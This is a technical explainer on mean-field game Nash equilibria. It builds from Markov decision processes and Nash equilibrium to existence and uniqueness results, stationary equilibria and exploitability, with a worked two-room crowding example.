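# Mean-field game Nash equilibria: exploitability, and why an equilibrium depends on the initial distribution

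## Background: decision problems, games and very large populations

A mean-field game is a mathematical model of a very large population of similar decision-makers, each of whom reacts to the share of the population in each possible situation. In road traffic, a standard example, a driver cares how many cars are on each road but not whose cars they are. The mathematicians Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, and independently the engineers Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines, set out the theory in 2006 and 2007. Its central concept is an equilibrium, a way of behaving that is best for each member of the population when everyone else behaves that way too. An equilibrium for one starting arrangement of the population is usually not an equilibrium for another, so it is important to measure how far a given way of behaving is from equilibrium. Both problems draw on two older theories,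 one about a single decision-maker and one about games among a few players.

### One decision-maker

The Markov decision process is the usual model of one person making decisions over time. At each step, the person is in a state s, picks an action a, receives a reward r(s, a), and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action (and perhaps the time), not on earlier history. Guo and Laurière (2026), in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, complete the model with a finite or infinite time horizon and an initial distribution μ₀, which gives the probability of starting in each state.

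A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, and possibly at each time. Its value function gives the expected total reward from a given state and time until the end. The optimal value function, V, gives the highest expected total reward that any policy can achieve from that state and time.

Backward induction finds that best policy by starting at the end. In the last period nothing comes afterwards, so the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward. One period earlier, each action is worth its immediate reward plus the average value of the states it can lead to, and the previous step has already supplied those values. In symbols, this is the Bellman equation:

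Vₜ(s) = max over a of [ rₜ(s, a) + Σ Pₜ(s′ | s, a) · Vₜ₊₁(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

A person spends two periods in a building with two rooms, L and R. At the start of each period, the person either stays put or moves to the other room, and moving gives a reward of −0.20. The person then receives a reward for the room they are in, which is −0.55 in L and −0.45 in R during the first period, and −0.70 in L and −0.30 in R during the second.

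| Decision | Stay | Move | Best | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second period, from L | −0.70 | −0.20 − 0.30 = −0.50 | move | −0.50 |
| Second period, from R | −0.30 | −0.20 − 0.70 = −0.90 | stay | −0.30 |
| First period, from L | −0.55 − 0.50 = −1.05 | −0.20 − 0.45 − 0.30 = −0.95 | move | −0.95 |
| First period, from R | −0.45 − 0.30 = −0.75 | −0.20 − 0.55 − 0.50 = −1.25 | stay | −0.75 |

In the third row, looking ahead changes the first choice. Someone who considered only the first period would stay in L, since 0.55 is less than 0.20 + 0.45, but would then have to move a period later and would lose 1.05 in total instead of 0.95.

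Backward induction takes much less work than comparing every policy. This toy problem has 16 policies without randomisation, but filling in the table takes only four comparisons. With ten states, five actions and twenty periods, there are roughly 10¹⁴⁰ such policies, while backward induction evaluates only a thousand combinations of state, time and action.

With an infinite horizon there is no last period to start from. Rewards are usually multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every period of delay, which keeps the total finite. The value of a state can then appear on both sides of its own equation. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives the example of a corridor of three cells in which a step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the walker in place. Entering the last cell earns 1, and γ is 0.9. From the middle cell,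 V = 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 × V, so V is 0.8/0.82, or about 0.976. From the first cell, which is one more successful step from the reward, the value is about 0.857.

The initial distribution μ₀ hardly matters for a single decision-maker. Backward induction finds the best action for every state and time, so its policy is optimal from L, from R, and from any initial distribution over the two. But Guo and Laurière point out that a policy can be optimal for a particular μ₀ and still prescribe bad actions in states that nobody starting from μ₀ ever reaches. In the two-room problem, a person who always starts in R never visits L under the best policy, so a bad action prescribed for L doesn't lower their reward, though it would if they started in L. Computing the best action in every state avoids this problem, but that no longer works once the rewards depend on a crowd.

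### A few players: Nash equilibrium

In a game, each player's reward depends on the other players' choices, so a player's best strategy depends on what the others do. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, dealt with this circularity by comparing lists of strategies, each with one strategy per player. One list "counters" another if every strategy in the first earns its player the most that player could get against the others' strategies in the second. A list that counters itself is an equilibrium point, now called a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone.

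Nash also proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium, provided players may randomise. For each list of strategies, the set of lists that counter it is convex, and the mapping from lists to these sets has a closed graph, which is a form of continuity. Shizuo Kakutani's theorem then guarantees a fixed point, a list that counters itself. Mean-field theory also treats an equilibrium as a fixed point.

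An equilibrium is not always a good outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the numbers Guo and Laurière use, two suspects each get 3 years if both confess and 1 year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets 5 years. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to confess. They then serve six years in total, instead of the two they would serve if both stayed silent. A game can also have more than one equilibrium. If two players each name a fruit, apple or banana, and each gets a payoff of 1 when the names match, then "both apple" and "both banana" are equilibria, and Nash's definition gives no way to choose between them.

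In games that unfold over time, each player faces an ordinary Markov decision process once the other players' policies are fixed, so backward induction can compute a best reply. The difficulty is finding policies that are all best replies to one another.

### Why more players make it infeasible

One difficulty is that a full description of a game needs a payoff for each joint action. With five actions per player, Garrido-Merchán counts 25 joint actions for two players, 9,765,625 for ten and about 95 trillion for twenty. Writing a game down this way is feasible only for very small games, according to *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011).

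The number of joint states also grows exponentially with the number of players. In Markov perfect equilibrium, the standard solution for games over time, each player's policy can depend on the current state of every player. If twenty players can each be in one of two rooms, there are 1,048,576 joint states, and a policy must specify what to do in each. Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub (2010) also argue in *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players* that, as the number of players grows, it becomes hard to believe that any real participant tracks exactly what all the others are doing.

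Even a game small enough to write down can be hard to solve. The complexity class PPAD contains certain problems that always have a solution, though finding one may be hard. Complexity theorists widely believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the hardest problems in the class, which are called PPAD-complete. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that computing a Nash equilibrium among four or more players is PPAD-complete. Two pairs of researchers independently extended the result to three players, as *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) recounts, and Chen and Deng then extended it to two. Approximate equilibria can also be hard to compute. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), the problem stays PPAD-complete when the permitted error shrinks only polynomially as the game grows. For a small constant error, a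 known algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is somewhat slower than polynomial, and Rubinstein showed that, under suitable complexity assumptions, no algorithm can do much better.

These are worst-case results, and they need not apply to games with special structure. For example, linear programming solves two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Games with a large population of similar players have a different kind of structure to exploit.

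### Replacing the others by a distribution

Adlakha and colleagues call a game anonymous when a player's rewards and transitions depend on the other players only through the fraction of them in each state. These fractions make up the population distribution, written μ. In the two-room building, μ is two numbers, the share of people in L and the share in R.

Anonymity alone makes the problem much smaller, but not small enough. Twenty people in two rooms have 21 possible head counts instead of just over a million arrangements. A hundred people spread over ten states still have about 4.3 trillion possible distributions, and the distribution changes at random as individuals move.

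The key step is to let the number of players go to infinity. One player's influence then disappears. A single move shifts the share of people in a room by a tenth among ten people, by a millionth among a million, and by nothing in the limit. The randomness disappears too, because individual luck averages out. If each person independently ends up in L with probability 0.6, the share in L typically differs from 0.6 by about 0.05 with 100 people and by about 0.0005 with a million. In the limit, the population distribution follows a predictable path that no single player can change.

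This turns each player's problem back into an ordinary Markov decision process, as the room charges in the table above illustrate. Suppose that in a very large population, 55% of people are in L and 45% in R during the first period, 70% are in L and 30% in R during the second, and each person pays a charge equal to the share of the population in the same room. A person deciding what to do takes these shares as given, so the calculation is exactly the same as before. The other players affect it only through two numbers per period, and adding more of them would make no difference.

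The step requires conditions. Adlakha and colleagues assume that random shocks strike players independently, and they also need every player to stay small. A snowstorm that slows every driver doesn't average out, however many drivers there are, so the population's path is random. Such a shared shock is called common noise. If a few firms can grow to dominate a market, the other firms cannot sensibly ignore them, however many firms there are.

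### Infinite populations before 2006

Traffic engineers and economists were using infinite populations decades before anyone spoke of mean-field games. *Stationary Anonymous Sequential Games with Undiscounted Rewards* (Więcek and Altman, 2014) traces the idea in road traffic to Wardrop's 1952 model, in which each driver is a negligible part of the flow and picks the route with the least expected delay. The classic example, from the economist Arthur Pigou, has two roads. One always takes 1 unit of time, and the other takes m, the fraction of drivers using it. The second road is faster whenever m is below 1, so everyone ends up on it and takes 1 unit. Garrido-Merchán works out that a planner who split the traffic in half would lower the average to 0.75. No individual driver can do this, because one car doesn't change m.

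In economics, Aumann (1964), in *Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, proposed modelling perfect competition with as many traders as there are points on a line, so that no single trader affects the market. Schmeidler (1973), in *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games*, applied this idea to games in general and extended Nash's existence theorem to them. "Nonatomic" means that no single player has any weight. Schmeidler also showed that an equilibrium exists in which nobody needs to randomise if, roughly, each player's payoff depends on the others only through the overall share choosing each action.

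Each player in these models chooses once, and no one's circumstances change. Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Rosenthal added time in 1988 with anonymous sequential games, in which each player has an individual state that changes from period to period, partly by chance and partly through the player's own actions, and collects discounted rewards over an infinite horizon. Each player therefore faces a Markov decision process, coupled to everyone else's through the population distribution. Jovanovic and Rosenthal proved that an equilibrium exists when the distribution evolves without randomness, and Bergin and Bernhardt (1989), in *Anonymous Sequential Games with Aggregate Uncertainty*, extended the proof to populations subject to common shocks.

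Much of the economic work that followed looked for a stationary equilibrium, in which the population distribution never changes. This simplifies the problem, because a player has to know only one distribution instead of a whole path, but it leaves aside what happens when the population starts from a different distribution. In Więcek and Altman's model, players observe the current population distribution and their policies can depend on it. However, the equilibrium they study starts from a distribution that stays constant, so this information never varies along the equilibrium path.

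### Crowds and traffic

Two applications, crowd movement and traffic, recur throughout the mean-field literature. In crowd movement the state is a person's position, typically a cell on a grid with walls, and at each step the person can move to a neighbouring cell. In Guo and Laurière's description, people are penalised for moving, some places are more attractive than others, and crowded cells are unpleasant. In their traffic model the state is the road a driver is on together with the time left before the driver can leave it, and the action is the next road to take. The population affects the rewards in crowd movement but the transitions in traffic, where a fuller road takes longer to get through.

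In both, a player needs to forecast a population whose members are making the same calculation. A simpler version of the two-room building shows the problem. Everyone may move once, at a cost of 0.2, and then loses the share of the population in their room. Suppose 80% start in L and everyone expects the split to stay at 80 to 20. A player in L expects to lose 0.8 by staying and 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 by moving, so everyone in L moves, while everyone in R stays. Each decision is optimal under the forecast, but the whole population ends up in R, so the forecast was wrong. Each mover has lost 1.2, and a player who had stayed in L would have lost nothing.

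## The mean-field Nash equilibrium: a policy that is best against the crowd it creates

The players in the two-room building made their forecast false by acting on it. In a mean-field Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is best against the forecast, and the population moves as forecast when everyone follows that policy.

Two groups published this idea in 2006. Lasry and Lions (2006), in *Jeux à champ moyen. II*, studied players who each steer a randomly moving state over a finite horizon. They described the equilibrium by a system of partial differential equations and proved general existence and uniqueness results for it. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, came from control engineering, and their motivating examples included wireless power control and road traffic. They began with a game of n agents in which each agent's movement and costs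 depend on an average over all the others. The exact Nash equilibrium of this game is infeasible to compute when n is large.

The solution came from statistical physics. When very many particles interact weakly, physicists can follow one typical particle whose motion depends on its own probability distribution, because that distribution also describes the other particles. Agents, unlike particles, choose how to move. So Huang and colleagues looked for a rule of behaviour that is optimal for an agent who treats the population's movement as given, and that reproduces this movement when all agents adopt it. They called the method "Nash certainty equivalence", but the field's name, "mean-field games", comes from Lasry and Lions.

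### The flow and the reward

Both requirements are easier to write down in discrete time, as Guo and Laurière do. Take an initial distribution μ₀ and suppose that everyone uses the same policy π. At time t, a share μₜ(s) of the population is in state s. A fraction πₜ(a | s) of those players takes action a, and a fraction Pₜ(s′ | s, a, μₜ) of the players who do so ends up in state s′. Adding up every way of arriving in s′ gives the next population distribution:

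μₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ μₜ(s) · πₜ(a | s) · Pₜ(s′ | s, a, μₜ),

where the sum runs over all states s and actions a. Starting from μ₀ and repeating this step until the end produces the population flow, written Φ(μ₀, π). The flow contains no randomness, since individual luck averages out in an infinite population.

The two-room game has the shortest flow possible. At time 0 a share m of the players is in L and the rest are in R. Each player stays, or moves at a cost of 0.2, and at time 1 loses the share of the population in the same room. A policy consists of two numbers, the probability p of moving for a player in L and the probability q for a player in R. The share in L at time 1, written x, is then

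x = m(1 − p) + (1 − m)q.

If m is 0.8, p is 0.25 and q is 0, then x is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. If the population starts evenly split and follows the same policy, x is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. Φ must take both arguments because a policy alone does not determine where the population goes.

The reward also has to keep apart what one player does and what the crowd does. Write μ, without a subscript, for a whole sequence of population distributions. Then

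J(μ₀, π; μ) = E[ Σ rₜ(sₜ, aₜ, μₜ) ]

is the expected total reward of a single player who starts in a state drawn from μ₀ and uses π while the population follows μ. The sequence μ can be any sequence at all, including one that π would never generate. Changing π in this formula changes the player's own path and leaves μ alone, since one player among infinitely many has no weight.

In the two-room game the only part of μ that matters to a player is x:

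| Starting room | Reward for staying | Reward for moving |
|---|---|---|
| L | −x | −0.2 − (1 − x) |
| R | −(1 − x) | −0.2 − x |

### The two conditions

A policy π and a flow μ form a mean-field Nash equilibrium from μ₀ if they meet two conditions.

- Optimality: J(μ₀, π; μ) ≥ J(μ₀, π′; μ) for every policy π′.
- Consistency: μ = Φ(μ₀, π).

Optimality makes π a best response to μ, and consistency makes μ the flow that π generates. Substituting the second condition into the first leaves a single requirement on π:

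J(μ₀, π; Φ(μ₀, π)) = max over π′ of J(μ₀, π′; Φ(μ₀, π)).

On the right-hand side, π′ appears only once, as the policy of the deviating player. Everyone else keeps to π, so the flow does not change. The difference between the two sides is the exploitability of π, the most that one player could gain by deviating.

The policies in this definition are population-blind, meaning they depend only on the player's own state and the time. Players don't need to observe the crowd because its flow is predictable. A player who knows μ₀ and what everyone else will do already knows the distribution at every later time. Huang and colleagues counted this as a practical advantage, since each agent needs only its own state and some general facts about the population. This depends on knowing μ₀, which appears in both conditions. A policy is therefore an equilibrium for a particular initial distribution, and calling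 it an equilibrium is incomplete without specifying that distribution.

### Solving the two-room game

According to the table of rewards, a player in L gains by moving if 0.2 + (1 − x) is less than x, which means x is above 0.6. A player in R gains by moving if x is below 0.4. These conditions cannot both hold, so players in L and R never have a reason to move at the same time.

In equilibrium, x must lie between 0.4 and 0.6, whatever the starting share m. If x were above 0.6, everyone in L would leave and everyone in R would stay, so x would be 0, a contradiction. If x were below 0.4, everyone in R would leave and everyone in L would stay, so x would be 1, which is also a contradiction.

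If x lies strictly inside that range, nobody wants to move, so x equals m. For every m between 0.4 and 0.6, the equilibrium is therefore for all players to stay where they are. One room may be more crowded than the other, but the difference is at most 0.2, which does not exceed the cost of moving.

If m is above 0.6, x cannot equal m, and the only remaining possibility is x = 0.6. At that value staying in L costs 0.6 and moving costs 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, so players who start in L are indifferent and may randomise. Players who start in R lose 0.4 by staying and 0.8 by moving, so they stay. Consistency then fixes the probability of moving. It requires m(1 − p) = 0.6, so

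p = 1 − 0.6/m.

When m is below 0.4, the two rooms swap roles. Players in L stay, and players in R move with probability q = 1 − 0.6/(1 − m), which leaves 60% of the population in R.

| Share starting in L | Probability of moving from L | Probability of moving from R | Share in L afterwards | Loss if starting in L | Loss if starting in R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | any | 0.6 | 0.6 | nobody starts there |
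| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0 | any | 0.4 | 0.4 | nobody starts there | 0.6 |

The top and bottom rows contain "any" because, as with a single decision-maker, optimality from μ₀ does not restrict behaviour in a room where nobody starts.

The 0.25 is slightly uncomfortable, because a player in L who faces a 60:40 split is equally well off staying or moving and has no personal reason to move with exactly that probability. The number comes only from consistency, since any other probability would produce a different split and players in L would no longer be indifferent. The 0.25 can also mean that a quarter of the players in L move for certain while the others stay. This gives the same flow, in the spirit of Schmeidler's result that in some very large games nobody needs to randomise.

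The equilibrium is also not quite the best the population could do. From m = 0.8, the average loss is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. A planner who could direct everyone would choose x to minimise

x² + (1 − x)² + 0.2 · |m − x|,

where the squares are the crowding losses (a share x of players each losing x, and likewise in R) and the last term is the cost of moving. The minimum is at x = 0.55, with an average loss of 0.555. The planner moves more people because each mover also relieves those who stay behind in the fuller room, a benefit that the mover does not collect. Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2024), in *Learning in Mean Field Games*, treat this planner's problem, usually called mean field control, alongside the game. The two differ in what stays fixed: the planner's choice of policy changes the flow, and a single player's choice does not.

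Halving the crowding terms in the planner's formula gives x²/2 + (1 − x)²/2 + 0.2 · |m − x|, and for every m, the x that minimises this is the equilibrium share. Guo and Laurière call a game "potential" when a single function like this generates its crowd effects, and the equilibria of such a game can sometimes be found by ordinary optimisation. Lasry and Lions noted in 2006 that their equations could be interpreted as an optimal control problem.

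### One equation runs backward and the other forward

The two-room game was easy because the whole future of the crowd came down to one unknown number. In a longer game the unknown is an entire flow, and finding it means solving two linked sets of equations. One is the Bellman equation, with the population distribution now inside the rewards and transitions:

Vₜ(s) = max over a of [ rₜ(s, a, μₜ) + Σ Pₜ(s′ | s, a, μₜ) · Vₜ₊₁(s′) ].

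A mean-field Nash equilibrium satisfies two equations. The first is the Bellman equation, which is solved backward from the last period. In states that the population visits, an equilibrium policy may use only actions that attain the maximum in this equation. The second is the forward equation for μₜ₊₁ given above, which is solved from μ₀ to the last period.

Neither calculation can be done first. The backward calculation starts from the distribution in the last period, which the forward calculation produces, and the forward calculation requires the policy that the backward calculation produces. For example, someone deciding whether to leave a crowded square has to know how crowded the next street will be in ten minutes. That depends on what the people in the square decide now, and their decisions depend on where they expect the crowd to be after that.

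Huang and colleagues wrote the same pair in continuous time. For a single class of agents, V(t, x) is the lowest expected cost from position x at time t, and it solves a Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the continuous-time counterpart of Bellman's:

−∂V/∂t = min over u of { f(x, u, μₜ) · ∂V/∂x + c(x, u, μₜ) } + (σ²/2) · ∂²V/∂x², with V(T, x) = 0.

Here u is the control, f is the speed it produces, c is the running cost and σ is the strength of the random noise. If φ(t, x) is the control that attains the minimum, the typical agent then moves according to

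dx = f(x, φ(t, x), μₜ) dt + σ dw, with the starting position drawn from μ₀,

where w is the noise, and the distribution of x at each time t has to equal μₜ. The condition at time T belongs to the backward equation and the condition at time 0 belongs to the forward one. Their full model has several classes of agents, each with its own initial distribution, and everyone's best control depends on the flows of all the classes.

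The initial distribution μ₀ appears only at the start of the forward equation, but changing it changes the later distributions, and through them the rewards, the values and the best actions. With a single decision-maker, these last three never depend on μ₀. In the table above, under the same rules, being in room L at time 0 is worth −0.6 if 80% of the population starts there and −0.5 if half does.

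### Why an equilibrium exists

Repeatedly computing best responses can fail to find an equilibrium. The method is to guess a flow, compute a best response to it, compute the flow that response generates, and repeat. In the two-room game with m = 0.8, a forecast of 80% in L empties L, as before, so the next forecast is 0%. Against that forecast, everyone chooses L, whichever room they start in, so the next forecast is 100%. This empties L again, and the forecasts alternate between 0% and 100% forever, never approaching the equilibrium at 60%.

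The procedure does converge if each round shrinks the error. Huang and colleagues used a constant c₁ for how strongly the best control reacts to a change in the flow, and c₂ for how strongly the flow reacts to a change in the control. If the product c₁c₂ is below 1, their system has exactly one solution. In an example with quadratic costs, they showed that c₁ becomes as small as needed when the population's influence on each agent is weak enough.

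That argument relies on controls that can change by small amounts. Guo and Laurière prove a version for finitely many states and actions, assuming that the best response to each flow is unique and varies continuously with the flow. A finite decision problem always has a deterministic best response, so a unique best response must be deterministic. There are only finitely many deterministic policies, and a continuous response can't jump between them, so it must be the same policy against every flow. The theorem therefore applies only to games where the crowd never affects the best response. In their example, one action always gives a higher reward than the other.

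The general result does not require the best response to be unique. It uses Kakutani's theorem, which Nash had used for games with a few players. Guo and Laurière assume only that rewards and transitions change continuously with the population distribution. The proof fixes μ₀ and starts from an arbitrary policy π.

1. Compute the flow Φ(μ₀, π).
2. Run backward induction against that flow to find the best actions in every state at every time.
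3. Collect all the policies that put probability only on those best actions.

This assigns a set of policies to every π. The set is never empty, because there is always at least one best action. It is convex, because a mixture of two policies that use only best actions also uses only best actions. The flow depends continuously on the policy, and the value of each action depends continuously on the flow, so an action that is best along a converging sequence of policies is still best in the limit. The assignment is therefore continuous enough for Kakutani's theorem, which gives a policy that belongs to its own set. That policy is an equilibrium from μ₀.

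Step 2 requires best actions in every state, including states that nobody reaches. This is more than an equilibrium needs, but it keeps the sets convex. Suppose one policy avoids a certain state and would act badly in it, while another enters that state and acts well there. Both may be optimal from μ₀, but their average sometimes enters the state and then sometimes acts badly, so it isn't optimal. Requiring best actions everywhere excludes the first policy. The proof therefore also shows that there is always at least one equilibrium that prescribes best actions even in states that nobody reaches.

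In the two-room game with m = 0.8, the theorem's fixed point is a forecast of 0.6. Forecasts below 0.4 lead to an actual share of 1 in L, forecasts between 0.4 and 0.6 lead to 0.8, and forecasts above 0.6 lead to 0. At 0.6 the actual share drops from above the forecast to below it, which is why the repeated guessing never settled. But at a forecast of exactly 0.6 the players in L are indifferent, so any actual share from 0 to 0.8 is possible, including 0.6.

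### Why the flow is unique

An equilibrium may not be unique. If players liked company instead of avoiding it, the population could gather in either room, so the same μ₀ could have several equilibria. Lasry and Lions's monotonicity condition rules this out by requiring, roughly, that crowding lowers rewards.

Take a game in which the crowd has no effect on transitions, and in which the reward splits into a private part and a crowd part:

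rₜ(s, a, μₜ) = gₜ(s, a) + fₜ(s, μₜ).

The game is strictly monotone if, for any two different distributions μₜ and μ′ₜ,

Σ [ fₜ(s, μₜ) − fₜ(s, μ′ₜ) ] · [ μₜ(s) − μ′ₜ(s) ] < 0,

with the sum over states. In words, when the population shifts, the states that gain people become less attractive on average than the states that lose them. With fₜ(s, μₜ) = −μₜ(s), the charge in the two-room game, the sum is minus the sum of the squared differences between the two distributions. If one forecast puts 60% in L and another puts 30% there, it comes to −0.18.

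Suppose that (π, μ) and (π′, μ′) are both equilibria from the same μ₀. Since π is a best response to μ, and π′ is a best response to μ′,

J(μ₀, π; μ) − J(μ₀, π′; μ) ≥ 0 and J(μ₀, π′; μ′) − J(μ₀, π; μ′) ≥ 0.

The crowd doesn't affect transitions, so a player who starts from μ₀ and uses π has state distribution μₜ at time t no matter what everyone else does. For the same reason a player who uses π′ has distribution μ′ₜ. Let G(π) be the expected total of the private rewards under π, which also does not depend on the crowd. The two inequalities become

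G(π) − G(π′) + Σ fₜ(s, μₜ) · [ μₜ(s) − μ′ₜ(s) ] ≥ 0,

G(π′) − G(π) + Σ fₜ(s, μ′ₜ) · [ μ′ₜ(s) − μₜ(s) ] ≥ 0,

where the sums now run over states and times. Adding them cancels the private rewards:

Σ [ fₜ(s, μₜ) − fₜ(s, μ′ₜ) ] · [ μₜ(s) − μ′ₜ(s) ] ≥ 0.

But strict monotonicity makes this sum negative if the two flows differ at any time, so there is only one equilibrium flow from μ₀.

The two-room game has a crowd charge only at time 1, so it is strictly monotone at time 1 but not at time 0. That is enough, because both flows equal μ₀ at time 0 and can differ only at time 1.

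The proof uses the shared initial distribution μ₀ when it replaces the distribution of a player who uses π′ with μ′ₜ. If μ′ started from a different distribution, a player who started from μ₀ and used π′ would not in general follow μ′, so the replacement would not in general be valid. The theorem therefore doesn't limit how much equilibria from different initial distributions can differ. For example, in the two-room game the unique flow from m = 0.8 ends with 60% in L, and the unique flow from m = 0.5 ends with 50% there.

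The theorem guarantees that the flow is unique, but not necessarily the policy. When everyone starts in L, 40% of them move to R in every equilibrium, but the policy can prescribe any action for players in R. Guo and Laurière add that the policy is also unique if the flow has only one best response.

Unlike the condition on c₁c₂, monotonicity does not limit the strength of the interaction. Multiplying the room charges by a hundred would make players react far more sharply, but the equilibrium flow from each m would still be unique, because uniqueness here depends only on the sign of the crowd effect.

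However, the assumption about transitions excludes many games of interest. In an epidemic model that Guo and Laurière describe, healthy people choose between socialising and keeping their distance, and the risk of infection for those who socialise is proportional to the infected share of the population. The same behaviour then leads to more illness when more people are already ill, so a player's own distribution depends on the crowd, and the proof fails at the step that replaces that distribution with μₜ. An equilibrium still exists, since the infection risk changes continuously with the infected share, but we can't use this argument to prove that it is unique. Displacement monotonicity, an alternative to Lasry and Lions's condition, guarantees uniqueness over any horizon in some continuous games without random noise, including models motivated by crowd motion in which the reward does not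 split into two parts.

### Stationary equilibrium

If the two-room game starts with 40% to 60% of the population in L, the distribution never changes. Laurière and colleagues distinguish games in which the population evolves from an initial configuration, like those so far, from stationary games, in which the population as a whole stays the same even though individuals may keep changing state. Stationary games usually have an infinite horizon, a discount factor γ, and rewards and transitions that do not depend on time.

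A stationary equilibrium consists of a time-independent policy π and a single distribution μ̄ such that π is a best response when the population stays at μ̄ forever, and such that the population does stay there when everyone uses π:

μ̄(s′) = Σ μ̄(s) · π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a, μ̄).

Solving for the equilibrium determines the distribution μ̄, so no initial distribution is specified in advance. The policy and μ̄ together are an equilibrium in the ordinary sense for a population that starts at μ̄.

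The connection is clearer in a version of the two-room game that repeats forever. In every period, players may move at a cost of 0.2 and then lose an amount equal to the share of the population in their room. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Suppose a share x is in L and nobody ever moves. A player who leaves L saves x − (1 − x) = 2x − 1 in this period and every later one, for a discounted total of (2x − 1)/(1 − 0.9) = 10(2x − 1). Staying is optimal if this total is at most 0.2, so x can be at most 0.51. By symmetry, x must be at least 0.49. Every split between 49% and 51% is therefore a stationary equilibrium. No others exist, because any movement would have to go in both directions to keep the split constant, and moving can't be worth the cost both ways.

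The game is strictly monotone and has a range of stationary equilibria. This is consistent with the uniqueness theorem because each one starts from a different initial distribution and is the only equilibrium flow from that distribution. If 80% of the players start in L, the equilibrium is not stationary. In the first period, just over 36% of the players in L move, which lowers the share there to 51%, and nobody moves after that.

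## Exploitability: how far a policy is from equilibrium

In the two-room game with everyone starting in L, 40% of the players move in equilibrium. A policy that moves 39% or 5% of them is not an equilibrium, though 39% is almost right. Algorithms for larger games nearly always stop at a policy that is close to an equilibrium but not exactly one, so their users need to measure the error. The usual measure is exploitability, the most that one player could gain by deviating.

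### From convex games to poker

The idea is half a century older than mean-field games. Nikaidô and Isoda (1955), in *Note on non-cooperative convex game*, introduced a function that compares two lists of strategies, x and y, in a game with finitely many players. In the notation of *ApproxED* (2023), it is

φ(x, y) = Σ [ uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x) ],

where the sum runs over the players, uᵢ is player i's payoff and x₋ᵢ is everyone else's part of x. Each term is what player i gains by switching alone from xᵢ to yᵢ. Choosing the best yᵢ for every player turns φ into a gap that depends only on x. The gap is never negative, since a player can always keep the old strategy, and it is zero exactly when x is a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma above, two silent suspects would each cut a 1-year sentence to nothing by confessing, so the gap is 2. When both confess, neither can do better alone and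 the gap is 0.

Game theorists call this gap exploitability, or NashConv. It can be useless in games with unlimited choices. *Game Theoretic Optimization via Gradient-based Nikaido-Isoda Function* (2019) gives the example of two players who each pick any number, where one receives the product of the numbers and the other pays it. Unless the opponent has picked 0, a player can gain without limit by picking ever larger positive or negative numbers, so the gap is infinite unless both pick 0. This problem doesn't arise in the games here, which have finitely many states and actions and bounded rewards.

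Exploitability became important in practice through computer poker, because matches between programs are a poor way to find their weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock breaks even on average against one that chooses at random, but anyone who notices the habit can beat it every time. *DeepStack* (2017) reports evidence of the same problem in poker.

Finding a program's worst case means computing a best response to it, which conventionally requires walking through the entire game tree. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, developed a technique that often avoids the full walk. Later, Bowling, Burch and colleagues reported in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that the two-player game with fixed bet sizes was "essentially weakly solved". The University of Alberta's *poker playing program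 knows when to fold em* (2015) explains "essentially" to mean that someone could play the best possible counter-strategy without a mistake for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years (about 61 million hands) and still not be certain of winning.

In *Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games*, Perrin, Perolat and colleagues (2020) extended exploitability to mean-field games and argued that it should be the standard test there. Because all players are alike, it is enough to measure how much one player could gain by changing policy, without summing over players.

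### Definition and computation

The exploitability of a policy π from an initial distribution μ₀ is

E(μ₀, π) = max over π′ of J(μ₀, π′; Φ(μ₀, π)) − J(μ₀, π; Φ(μ₀, π)).

(E( ) is unrelated to the expectation E[ ] in the definition of J.) Both terms use the flow that π generates from μ₀, which one player's deviation doesn't change. Taking π′ = π gives a difference of zero, so E cannot be negative. It is zero exactly when π is a mean-field Nash equilibrium from μ₀. A policy with E of at most ε is an ε-equilibrium.

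The calculation has three steps.

1. Roll the population forward from μ₀ under π to get the flow.
2. Hold that flow fixed and solve the best response backward with the Bellman equation.
3. Subtract the reward that π earns against the flow from the reward of the best response.

Computing exploitability doesn't require knowing the equilibrium. If all players in the two-room game start in L and stay there, the share in L is 1 and each player loses 1. A player who moved instead would lose only 0.2, so E is 0.8. If the players move with probability 0.3, the share in L is 0.7. Staying then gives a loss of 0.7 and moving gives a loss of 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so the policy's average loss is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.64. The best response is to move, which loses 0.5, so E is 0.14.

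| Probability of moving from L | Share in L afterwards | Loss by staying | Loss by moving | Average loss | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

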